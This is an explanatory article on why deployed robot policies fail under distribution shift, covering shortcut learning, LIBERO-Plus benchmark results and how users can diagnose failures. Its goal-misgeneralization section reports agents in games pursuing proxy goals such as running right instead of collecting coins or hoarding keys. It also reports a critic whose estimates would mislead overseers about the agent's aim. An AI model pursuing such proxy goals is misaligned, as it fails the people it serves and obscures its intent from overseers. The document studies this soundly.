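# When a deployed agent fails because its surroundings or its task changed: how users can find the cause and correct it

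## What can change after a policy is deployed

A policy is the learned rule that a robot or other artificial agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Engineers train a policy on examples and then release it to people who had no part in the training. Some of its later failures occur because the user's surroundings differ from the training scenes, because the user wants something other than what the engineers trained for, or both. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use distribution shift.

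*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with a household robot. Someone buys a robot that the manufacturer trained in a factory, takes it home and tells it "get my mug". The robot crashes because it saw only ceramic and metal mugs in the factory, and the owner's mug is glass. The owner doesn't know this. If the robot ran into the coffee table, the owner might reasonably blame the table or where the mug was.

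The story is invented, and the accompanying experiments ran in three simulated environments, none of them a kitchen. The premise has since become less hypothetical. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced a humanoid that their company, 1X, sells to households for $20,000, with first deliveries planned for 2026. The company says the robot arrives able to do basic tasks, and that the owner books a company employee to guide it through any chore it does not know. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech news report, adds that owners can steer the robot themselves with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset. In an early press trial, the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, with a person controlling every movement.

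A robot may fumble a glass mug because its training left out glass or because its sensors barely detect it. In *StereoPolicy* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a real robot arm tried to hang up cups of three materials. With ordinary colour images, the policy succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts with plastic, 10 of 20 with steel and 1 of 20 with glass. Policies that relied on a depth sensor never succeeded with the glass cup, which was missing from the sensor's reconstruction of the scene. More training examples are a more promising remedy for a gap in training than for a sensor that barely detects glass.

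### The terms, in words and in symbols

A state is the situation at one moment, including where the arm and the mug are and what else is on the table. The agent usually has only an observation of the state, such as a camera image. An action is what the agent does next, such as a small movement of a joint. A reward is a number that scores an action in a given state and formally represents what somebody wants. A rollout is one run of the policy from a starting state to the end of the attempt. A demonstration is a recorded run in which a person performs the task as the agent should.

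Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, training adjusts the policy until its action for each recorded observation matches the person's. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that this assumes the demonstrator acted optimally. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also describes a less direct method, inverse reinforcement learning, which first infers a reward from the demonstrations and then looks for a policy that maximises it. Fine-tuning trains an already trained policy further on a small set of new data.

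In symbols, Peng and colleagues describe an environment by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). The policy is a function π_θ from S to A, where θ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A rollout is the sequence (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …) up to the last step. For a policy that outputs probabilities, behaviour cloning picks the θ that minimises

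−Σ log π_θ(a | s), summed over the recorded pairs (s, a).

That sum runs only over states in the demonstrations, so it doesn't directly constrain what the policy does in states unlike those. Peng and colleagues make the strong claim that the policy can behave arbitrarily when the starting states change. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a small error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success once the robot moves, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot then reaches. The robot's own actions lead it into those states, so a slightly wrong reach can leave it in a state that no demonstration includes.

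Let S_tr be the starting states used in training and R the training reward. Let S_te be the starting states in the user's home and R′ the reward that would capture what the user wants. A state shift is a change from S_tr to S_te, and a reward shift is a difference between R and R′.

Peng and colleagues train their simulated agents by behaviour cloning, on as few as ten demonstrations. This method does not use the reward R, which describes what the demonstrations achieve (in the simplest environment, reducing the distance to a goal). Several different rewards can usually describe the same ten demonstrations equally well, which is one reason a user's wish can differ from the training reward without anybody noticing.

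### State shift and reward shift

The glass mug example, as first described, is a state shift. The task is the same for the owner as it was at the factory, to fetch a mug without breaking it, and only the scene is new.

For reward shift Peng and colleagues use the instruction "get the fruit". The factory trained the robot to get apples. The user means any fruit. If the bowl at home holds only apples, the robot performs perfectly and the difference between R and R′ stays hidden. Put oranges in the bowl and it comes out, in one of two ways. Perhaps oranges lay about in the factory too, and every demonstrator walked past them to the apples. The scene at home is then familiar, the robot ignores the oranges exactly as its training intended, and only the wish has changed. Or perhaps the factory never had oranges, in which case scene and wish have both changed and the robot may do anything at all.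 A user who gets no orange sees much the same failure either way. (Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent acts competently in a new setting but towards a goal other than the intended one.)

The fruit user wants something broader than the training reward, but other users want something narrower. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2025) tested a current vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A user's own object was placed between two lookalikes, and the model was given instructions such as "select my slipper". The model treated "my slipper" as any slipper and picked correctly in 30.0% of trials, about what guessing among three objects would give.

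Users may also want the same task done in a different way. A robot that bangs a drawer shut has completed the task, but the user may have wanted it closed gently. *TacStyle* (2026) separates the task, such as pushing a door, from the style, such as slowly or forcefully, and has the robot infer the style from demonstrations and from prompts like "more gently than before". *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark of 312 simulated tasks, scores task completion separately from satisfaction of the user's preference.

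Some changes fit neither heading. The starting image and the user's goal can be the same as in training while the physical rules that determine how one state leads to the next have changed. For example, a full mug can look like an empty one but weigh far more. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), the agent handles this kind of change by comparing the predicted and actual outcomes of its actions and revising an internal estimate of the physics, while the policy's parameters stay fixed. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) lists hidden mass, friction, fragility and the robot's own body among the things that can vary. A failure may also involve no shift at all. *Physical AI* also lists training choices and the number of past observations a policy takes in as things to check when imitation fails.

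### Why the designer cannot settle what matters

If the manufacturer hears about the glass mug, an obvious repair is data augmentation, which means making extra training examples by editing existing ones to change features that should not affect the action. The engineers take a demonstration of someone lifting a ceramic mug, edit the images so that the mug looks like glass, keep the recorded movements, and train the policy on the edited demonstration. If the glass mug has a similar size and shape, the recorded movements will still work, so the engineers don't need to record a new demonstration.

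But another customer owns the same glass object and considers it a cup. When this customer says "get my mug", the robot should leave the glass alone and look for something else. The photograph of the table and the instruction are identical in both homes. For the first customer, the material is task-irrelevant because changing it should not change the robot's behaviour. For the second, it is task-relevant, so the augmentation that corrects the first robot makes the second one fetch the glass by mistake.

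A concept is a feature a person can name, such as an object's colour, shape or presence. When two states s and s′ differ in only one concept, that concept is task-irrelevant for those states if the same action best serves R′ in both. Gao and colleagues use a similar test. They count a change as "behavioral" if an expert policy, meaning one that succeeds at the task, would have to change its actions in response. The task's success function determines what counts as success, so the same change of material can be "visual" under one user's idea of success and "visual and behavioral" under another's.

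A mug on a higher shelf also requires different movements, whatever the user prefers, so Peng and colleagues treat a changed location as task-relevant for everyone. Designers can prepare for changes in location, but not for changes whose relevance depends on what the user means. More data does not help with the latter. Even if the factory recorded ten thousand glass mugs, an engineer would still have to decide whether to label them as mugs. Relevance is also not always a yes-or-no question. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a user may accept blue and green but not red, a pattern their method does not handle.

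Written instructions do not yet free the manufacturer from guessing what a robot's user wants, though they will probably help more as models improve. When Lee and colleagues replaced "my slipper" with a detailed verbal description of the object, success at picking it out rose only to between 40 and 45%. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, current models struggled to follow preferences stated in the instruction, though they could learn a preference when trained on demonstrations of it. Users also have to know what to mention, and few would think to say that their mug is glass.

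### What the user knows and what the user lacks

Each kind of shift is a difference between two things, and no single party knows both. The designer knows S_tr and R, while the user can see S_te and knows R′, even if only by recognising the right behaviour when it happens. This is why Peng and colleagues can describe both shifts as unknown to both the model and the user.

Only the user can supply information that depends on R′. The most basic example is whether a rollout succeeded, which Peng and colleagues ask the user to judge because there is no formula for R′ from which to compute it. The user can also demonstrate the wanted behaviour in the scene where the robot failed, and can say, when asked, whether a mug's material should matter. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) gives the general reason for asking users: preferences depend on details of context that designers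 often do not know before a robot reaches its owner.

Sometimes very little input goes a long way. Lee and colleagues gave their system about five pictures of the user's object, had it highlight the matching object in the camera image, and rewrote the instruction to refer to the highlight. Correct selection rose from 30.0% to 80.0%, and success at picking the object up and placing it rose from 18.8% to 58.8%, with no change to the model's parameters. (They took the pictures with the robot's own cameras, which is kinder to the system than a phone snapshot would be.)

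The user cannot inspect the training data, so cannot know that it lacked glass. The user also has no access to the training reward or the parameters, and the parameters would mean nothing to most people. Peng and colleagues rule out retraining with a new reward because of its cost and because writing the reward takes a specialist. They also rule out asking for many varied demonstrations, which would take too much of the user's time. Their method needs one demonstration and a few answers from the user, and it treats the policy as a black box that can be run but not inspected.

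### An order of work

The user first has to notice the failure, which is easy with a crash but much harder when a robot always brings an apple to someone who would sometimes prefer a pear. The next step is to determine whether the robot attempted the wrong thing, or attempted the right thing and failed to carry it out. A robot that reached for the glass mug and dropped it needs different help from one that drove past it. It then makes sense to try easy fixes that leave the parameters unchanged, such as rewording the instruction, moving the mug or supplying a few pictures. These may often be enough.

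If the failure keeps coming back, the user needs to find its cause, and a machine can help by generating a counterfactual demonstration, which is a run of the same policy in an edited scene. It might show that the robot succeeds when the mug is ceramic instead of glass. Knowing that glass caused the crash doesn't settle how to correct it, so before any training, the user has to decide whether glass should matter. Peng and colleagues use this order in their procedure, which makes sense because fine-tuning on edited demonstrations with the wrong answer would teach the second customer's robot to fetch the glass mug every time. After training, someone should test the robot on the glass mug again, in more than one spot, and on the ceramic mugs it could already handle, because training on a handful of new examples can damage existing skills.

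## Failures when the surroundings change

The owner of a household robot discovers a state shift by accident, when a new mug or a moved lamp exposes it. Researchers can produce the shift themselves by changing one thing at a time and counting how often a policy still succeeds. They do most of this in simulation, where they can alter a scene a thousand times with little effort.

Many of them start from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects, for example putting a can of alphabet soup in a basket. By 2025, several vision-language-action models completed more than 95% of these tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on versions of LIBERO's 40 tasks altered in seven ways. They moved the camera overlooking the table, changed the starting angles of the arm's joints, reworded the instruction, changed the lighting, replaced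 the textures of the walls and tabletop, blurred or fogged the camera images, and rearranged the objects by adding unneeded ones or moving the one the task required.

The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the ten models. OpenVLA is an openly available model, OpenVLA-OFT is a faster and more precise version of it, and π0 comes from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Model | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Textures | Image noise | Layout |
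|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

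Averaged over all ten models, moving the camera cost 62 percentage points and changing the arm's starting pose cost 60. Image noise cost 40, layout and lighting about 30 each, rewording 25 and new textures 23. (The low cost of rewording is less reassuring than it looks, because some of these models barely use the instruction.)

The two most damaging changes are moving the camera and starting the arm from a different pose. The camera's position is task-irrelevant, because when only the camera moves, everything on the table stays where it was and the same movements would still work. A different starting pose requires different first movements, and the demonstrations may include few examples of them.

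Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is fair for some of them. In some tests they turned the camera by as little as 2 degrees, but in others they moved it to as much as twice its original distance or swung it a long way round the scene. They moved only the overlooking camera. A second camera on the robot's wrist still supplied a familiar close-up, which probably explains much of the difference between the two OpenVLA-OFT rows. When the researchers blacked out the overlooking camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of attempts.

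A new home rarely differs from the training scenes in only one respect. Fei and colleagues therefore also applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each test. Let s_00 be the success rate with neither change, s_10 and s_01 the rates with one change each, and s_11 the rate with both. Their measure of how two changes interact is a covariance, and a little algebra shows that it is negative exactly when

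s_11 / s_00 < (s_10 / s_00) × (s_01 / s_00).

Suppose two changes each leave 80% of the original successes when made alone. If their effects were independent, both together would leave 64%. A negative covariance means they leave less, and Fei and colleagues consistently found negative covariances. Scores for single changes are therefore likely to overstate how well a policy will perform when several changes occur at once.

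### Memorised positions

Fei and colleagues concluded, mainly from their layout tests, that the policies had memorised where the target usually stood and had not really learned to recognise it. Five of the models, including π0 and UniVLA, performed almost as well when extra objects appeared on the table, but success dropped sharply when the target itself moved.

This goes a step beyond their evidence. An extra object on the table does not change the correct movements, but a moved target requires movements that the demonstrations may not have included. A policy could recognise the soup and still be unable to reach it in a new place. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to look at where the arm goes when it fails.

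In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models in simulation. They swapped the positions of the target and another object, left the instruction unchanged, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the target's old position, on whatever was now there. The sixth, π0.5, a successor to π0, usually did the same but reached the moved target in 42 of 200 runs.

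A smaller experiment in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) supports the same conclusion. After the named fruit and another object swapped places, the policy grasped the right fruit in only 3 of 18 runs. That count may slightly understate how often the policy reached for the right fruit, since the measure could not distinguish a reach for the wrong object from a fumbled grasp of the right one.

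These results support the memory explanation, but either of two cues could be sending the arm back to the old position. In training, both the scene's appearance and the object's name in the instruction were paired with that position. Zhang and colleagues separated the two cues by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models still went to the position from the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to where the newly named object had been in its own training scenes, even though it was now somewhere else.

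Both habits are shortcuts, meaning that the policy relies on a cue that accompanied the right action in training but may not accompany it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call the first a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut. In either case, an owner would see the robot arm close on the spot where the mug used to be.

The researchers then looked inside π0.5 to see whether it had lost track of the moved object or had located it and gone elsewhere. The words of an instruction can affect this model's movements by two routes: by picking out the matching part of the camera image, which then guides the arm, or by influencing the movement directly. Under a stricter count that excluded possibly lucky grasps, the unmodified model reached the moved target in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route increased it to 64. In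 the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 runs with the direct route blocked.

So π0.5 could often find the moved object in the image, but a learned link between the object's name and its training position usually overrode that information. When the object is in its training position, the image and the learned link lead to the same reach, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal the conflict.

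Zhang and colleagues turned this finding into a correction that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps. If v is the adjustment it would normally make, the corrected adjustment is

v + 5 v_g − v_d,

where v_g is the part of v that disappears when the route through the image is blocked, and v_d is the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked. On ten tasks with swapped objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. On the original LIBERO tasks it fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The model must already have had some of the skill needed to reach the new positions, since the correction taught it nothing.

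The correction did not help with the barbecue sauce, because the model could not reliably pick out the bottle in the image and so there was nothing useful to amplify. An existing method that strengthens the whole instruction reduced successful reaches for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the failed reaches ended at the soup's old position. This gives owners a reason not to expect much from repeating the object's name with more emphasis.

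How far the target moves also matters. In a separate test, which left the old position empty, π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those that had moved further. OpenVLA-OFT reached at most 5% at any distance.

A good score on the layout tasks in *LIBERO-Plus* is weak evidence that a policy can find objects. Those tasks mix added objects with displaced targets, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 72.6% of them when Zhang and colleagues tested it. When the target swapped places with another object, its success rate was 0.6%.

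### How training creates a shortcut

When two cues always occur together in a policy's demonstrations, training does little to make the policy separate them. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) formalized this problem for large robot datasets in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. These datasets usually combine collections from many laboratories. Each laboratory has its own cameras, furniture and tasks, so a background or viewpoint can reveal which collection a recording came from, and therefore which task the robot was probably doing.

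Let u be a task-relevant factor, such as the target's position, and v a task-irrelevant one, such as the camera's viewpoint. Suppose that a dataset combines two collections of equal size that have no positions and no viewpoints in common, and that u and v vary independently within each collection. Xing and colleagues measure the link between u and v across the whole dataset by their normalised mutual information, which is 0 if neither reveals anything about the other and 1 if each determines the other. In this case it equals

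4 / (C + 4).

Here C is the total entropy, in bits, of u and v within the two collections. Entropy measures variety, so a factor with a single value has 0 bits and a factor with four equally likely values has 2. If each collection has one position and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the viewpoint fully reveals the position. With four of each in both collections, C is 8 and the link weakens to one third. The researchers also show that overlap between the collections lowers the link's maximum possible strength.

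To test the idea, they trained three policies in simulation on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own range of viewpoints and object positions. They then tested the policies with object positions from one set and viewpoints from the other. Policies trained on narrow, widely separated ranges of viewpoints wrongly did the task that had gone with the test viewpoint in training. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together reduced this error in all three policies.

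More variety can also reduce performance. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success rate on new combinations fell to zero. The extra viewpoints had made it easier for the model to tell the tasks apart without reading the instruction.

They repeated the test on a real arm with two cameras. They fine-tuned π0 on one object filmed from the first viewpoint and another object filmed from the second. When they then swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded in only 20% of attempts. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised this to 75%. Some of the gain could have come from having more demonstrations, but success also rose from 20% to 55% when the researchers made no new recordings and instead generated images of the existing demonstrations from the other viewpoint.

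An owner could create the same kind of shortcut while trying to help. If the owner gives every mug demonstration in one corner of the kitchen and every plate demonstration in another, the robot can learn to tell the two chores apart by the corner.

A policy can also tie a movement to the object it was learned on. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a real arm with 16 demonstrations for each of two pairings, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back by 5 cm. They then tested the swapped pairings, such as rotating the banana. Across four such scenarios, π0.5 scored 95.8% on the pairings it had trained on and 38.2% on the swapped ones, with partial credit for choosing the right object or the right movement. It usually chose the right object but made the wrong movement, for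 example moving the banana back when told to rotate it.

Tsagkas and colleagues' own design, w²VLA, scored 91.7% on the swapped pairings. It takes in the object's location and the required movement through separate parts of the network, and its training hides the detailed image features half the time so that the policy can't predict the movement from the object's appearance. But on *LIBERO-Plus*, its score fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved, even with the simulator supplying the objects' outlines. They explain that the policy had learned to convert a location in the image into an arm movement, and that this conversion holds only for the camera position used in training.

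### Scores since 2025

The results in the first table are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models do much better. The next table gives success rates in per cent on the final version of *LIBERO-Plus*, which has 10,030 altered tasks. Scores on this version run slightly lower than those in the first table because Fei and colleagues removed tasks that most models could already solve.

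| Model | Trained on altered scenes? | Camera | Starting pose | Layout | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | No | 55.6 | 21.7 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| The same model after further training | Yes | 92.8 | 30.3 | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| ABot-M0 | No | 65.7 | 60.8 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| π0.5 | Not stated | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| ΔWAM | "Official demonstrations" | 60.9 | 96.2 | 58.4 | 87.8 (disputable) |

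The first two rows come from Fei and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose by 37 percentage points, but the training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by only about 5 degrees, so the gain is weak evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar viewpoints.

The further training helped much less when the arm's starting pose changed. The researchers made the new runs by replaying movements from the original demonstrations in the altered scenes and keeping the runs that succeeded. This works when the lighting or the camera changes, but not when the target moves, because the old movements would miss it. The training set therefore contained no moved targets, and it contained no changed starting poses either.

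Later models reached similar totals without that practice. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the model ABot-M0 on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and tested it on all 10,030 altered tasks without further training. It succeeded on 80.0% of them. Changes to lighting and textures now caused few failures, with success rates of about 95% and 94%, but the model still did worst when the camera or the starting pose changed. Ma and colleagues ran each altered task only once, so their result doesn't show whether the model would succeed at the same task twice in a row.

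The last two rows come from *ΔWAM* (2026), which presents a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. Its reported total of 87.8% would be the highest in the table, but it does not match the policy's scores for the seven separate changes. Averaging those scores, weighted by the number of tasks of each kind, gives about 82.8%, which would put the policy behind π0.5. The same calculation for π0.5 gives 85.6%, in line with its reported total. Whichever total is right, ΔWAM handles a new starting pose very well, but it handles a new layout worse than the much older OpenVLA-OFT does.

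The comparison in *ΔWAM* also includes a rerun of π0, which succeeded in 61.0% of the tasks with a moved camera. Fei and colleagues had found 13.8% for π0 on the same part of the benchmark. The details of training or testing must matter a lot to produce such a large gap between two tests of nominally the same model, so no single row in either table deserves much weight.

Some of the remaining weaknesses look fixable. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) tested policies on another set of simulated tasks, with images from four cameras. New camera positions lowered π0.5's score by 16 points, but lowered the score of a policy designed to work with different camera arrangements by less than 1 point.

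A model that handles changes well on one benchmark may handle them less well on another. *ΔWAM* also covers RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven kinds of change to simulated tasks for two-armed robots. There π0.5 scored 58.6% overall, compared with 85.7% on *LIBERO-Plus*. When the camera was moved, it scored 45.6%, the highest of the six models tested.

Real arms can also have trouble with changes that hardly matter in simulation. On *LIBERO-Plus*, π0.5 succeeded in 96.9% of the simulated tasks with altered lighting. The *ΔWAM* experiments also tested it on a real arm with a dexterous hand, where it had to move ingredients in a requested order. Its average progress score, out of 1, was 0.73 under normal conditions, 0.53 under red light, 0.10 under green light and 0.10 with a different tabletop background. Each of these real-arm scores is based on only three trials. Green lighting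 is rare in kitchens, but a new tablecloth is an ordinary change.

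## Failures when the wanted result changes

The robot arms that closed on a target's old position made a well-practised reach to the wrong place. Competent pursuit of a wrong goal is called goal misgeneralization. By contrast, an agent that loses its capability gets stuck, wanders or drops things, and no goal explains its behaviour.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Unlike behaviour cloning, this method trains on the reward R itself, so it is clear which result the designers rewarded.

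### Two explanations of the same behaviour

Their definition compares two explanations of a rollout τ. Either the agent was pursuing some goal G, or it was a "device", meaning a policy that nobody optimised for any goal. The probability of the rollout under each explanation is

p_agt(τ) = Σ_G p_agt(τ | G) η_agt(G)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d).

In the upper line, η_agt(G) is the weight that goal G has before anyone sees the rollout, and p_agt(τ | G) is the probability that an agent pursuing G would behave this way. The lower line does the same for each possible device d. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and, on average over its rollouts there,

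p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

The same quantities indicate which goal the agent seems to have. After the rollout, each goal's weight is proportional to p_agt(τ | G) η_agt(G).

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a small grid, where the goal is a square to reach. One policy walked to the square where the goal had been in training, although the goal had moved. The calculation gave a 0.9999 probability that this policy was pursuing a goal. A policy that had memorised a single route, and behaved randomly when its starting square changed, scored 0.07. A policy that always found the goal also scored 0.9999, so the definition also needs the condition about low reward.

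Nobody can compute this sum for a kitchen robot, because it requires a list of every goal the robot might have and a sensible weight for each. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable. Users can still apply the definition to a failed run by asking whether it would have been a good attempt at some goal.

### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

The main experiments used simple video games with program-generated levels, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a few levels. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

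Both "run right" and "reach the wall" fit this behaviour. To distinguish between them, the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through, so "run right" is the better description.

The training method also produces a critic, a second part of the system that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the character was touching the wall, and seeing a coin did not discernibly change the estimate. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same training, so the critic's estimates would have misled anyone using them to find out what the agent was trying to do.

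In a maze game, a mouse learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. It kept relying on the corner even after training in which the cheese's position varied within a small region there.

Both of these agents confused an object with a place. In a second maze, the target in training was a yellow diagonal line at random positions, so the agent could not find it by heading for a fixed place. The researchers then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, leaving out runs in which the red line blocked the way to the gem). Colour and shape had both identified the target in training, so the agent could have learned to follow either. Langosco and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization only if they assume the agent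 was meant to collect lines.

The last game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. The test levels reversed that ratio, but the agent still pursued keys as if they were the goal. It routinely collected all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half, and sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory display.

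Langosco and colleagues state two conditions necessary for this kind of failure. First, the training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in a new setting, since an agent that has only memorised sequences of actions will just fail there. Second, there must be a proxy, meaning another goal that goes together with the intended one in training but not later. Both conditions are easy to meet, but they don't guarantee the failure, because the agent may still learn the intended goal. The researchers expect agents to prefer proxies that are easier to recognise or that offer more frequent rewards, as keys did compared with chests.

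### A wrong goal or a new wish

In all of these games the reward stayed the same. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin both before and after they moved it, and the new level showed that the agent had learned something else. In a reward shift, the wanted result changes. The robot that brings only apples does perfectly under the factory's reward R but fails under the user's reward R′, whereas the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin fails even under its original reward.

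Anyone who can score the failed run with R can therefore tell the two apart, but the user can't. Suppose a stranger watches the CoinRun agent run past a coin. The designers may have rewarded collecting coins, and the agent learned to run right instead. Or they may have rewarded finishing the level, in which case the agent is doing exactly that and only the stranger cares about coins. The run looks the same in both cases, and the stranger knows neither the reward nor where the coins were in training.

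Designers can correct a wrongly learned goal without consulting the user, by training the agent in scenes where the proxy and the real goal require different actions (moving the coin in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal). But when the user's wish is new, the user has the missing information, and more training on R only makes the agent better at something the user doesn't want.

The boundary is less clear for policies that learn from demonstrations, because nobody may have written down the intended reward. Instructions blur it further, because the makers of a vision-language-action model presumably intend it to do whatever the instruction asks. If a user asks for the butter in a scene where every demonstration fetched the soup, the request is new to that scene, but the makers still intend the robot to follow the instruction. A robot that fetches the soup fails to do what either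 the user or the makers wanted.

### Robots that barely use the instruction

Fei and colleagues tested this on LIBERO's four suites of ten tasks each. They first gave the models an empty instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, and they report that its performance dropped significantly only on the Long suite, whose tasks have several steps.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *When Vision Overrides Language* and found a different weakness. The table gives the success rates they reported, in per cent.

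| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0 | Given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0 | Removed | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5 | Removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |

Without an instruction, all three models' success rates collapsed on the Goal suite, while OpenVLA-OFT lost only about 10 points on Long. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports the same pattern for a single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four suites, which succeeded in 10% of the Goal tasks and 100% of the Object tasks when the instructions were unreadable. Two independent retests agree on the Goal result, so it is the safer one to rely on.

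The way the suites are built explains this. The Goal suite has one scene and ten possible tasks, so a policy can identify its task only from the instruction. In the Object suite, each task has its own arrangement of surrounding objects, so a policy can identify the task from the arrangement without using the instruction.

π0 needed the instruction much more than the other two models did. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar result for π0 when every instruction was a generic command such as "do something": that experiment gave 43.4% on Object and 2.2% on Goal. A steering method from the same paper raised the Object score to 96.2% but the Goal score only to 5.4%. "Do something" doesn't name an object, so a policy that succeeds with it must be taking the task from the scene. That looks like robustness as long as the user wants the usual thing.

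A better test is to ask the robot for a different object. When Fei and colleagues did this without changing the scene, success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the runs they examined, the robot carried out the original task. In one run it picked up the alphabet soup when asked for butter, and in another scene it picked up the butter when asked for tomato sauce.

Xie and Alanwar ran a larger version, with 21,350 runs of OpenVLA-OFT across this and related tests. They kept the starting scene fixed, changed the instruction to another task that was possible there, and checked which task the robot completed. On the Goal suite, it completed the newly requested task in 97% of runs. On the Object suite, it did so in 0 to 1% and completed the scene's original task in 97 to 100%. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene behaved the same way, so the same model can follow a changed instruction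 almost always in one scene and almost never in another. An owner who tests whether a robot follows changed instructions in one room may therefore learn little about whether it will do so in another.

π0.5 was less extreme. On the Object suite it completed the new task in 28% of runs, the old one in 30% and neither in 42%. To an observer, those last runs would look like plain clumsiness, yet π0.5 almost always succeeds in these scenes when the instruction matches them. The conflict between scene and instruction must have caused most of them. Some may be reaches to a place where the named object used to be, the habit that Zhang, Li and colleagues found in this model.

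Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes, including some with objects that had only been background in training or had not appeared at all. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of runs and the task it had been trained to do in that scene in 78.6%. π0 did so in 9.6% and 45.0% of runs, and π0.5 in 13.2% and 60.9%. When only the target object changed, π0.5 completed the requested task in 5.8% of runs, far below the 28% that Xie and Alanwar measured in a similar test. The success rate evidently depends heavily on which replacement tasks are chosen, so neither figure should be taken as the model's general rate of following instructions.

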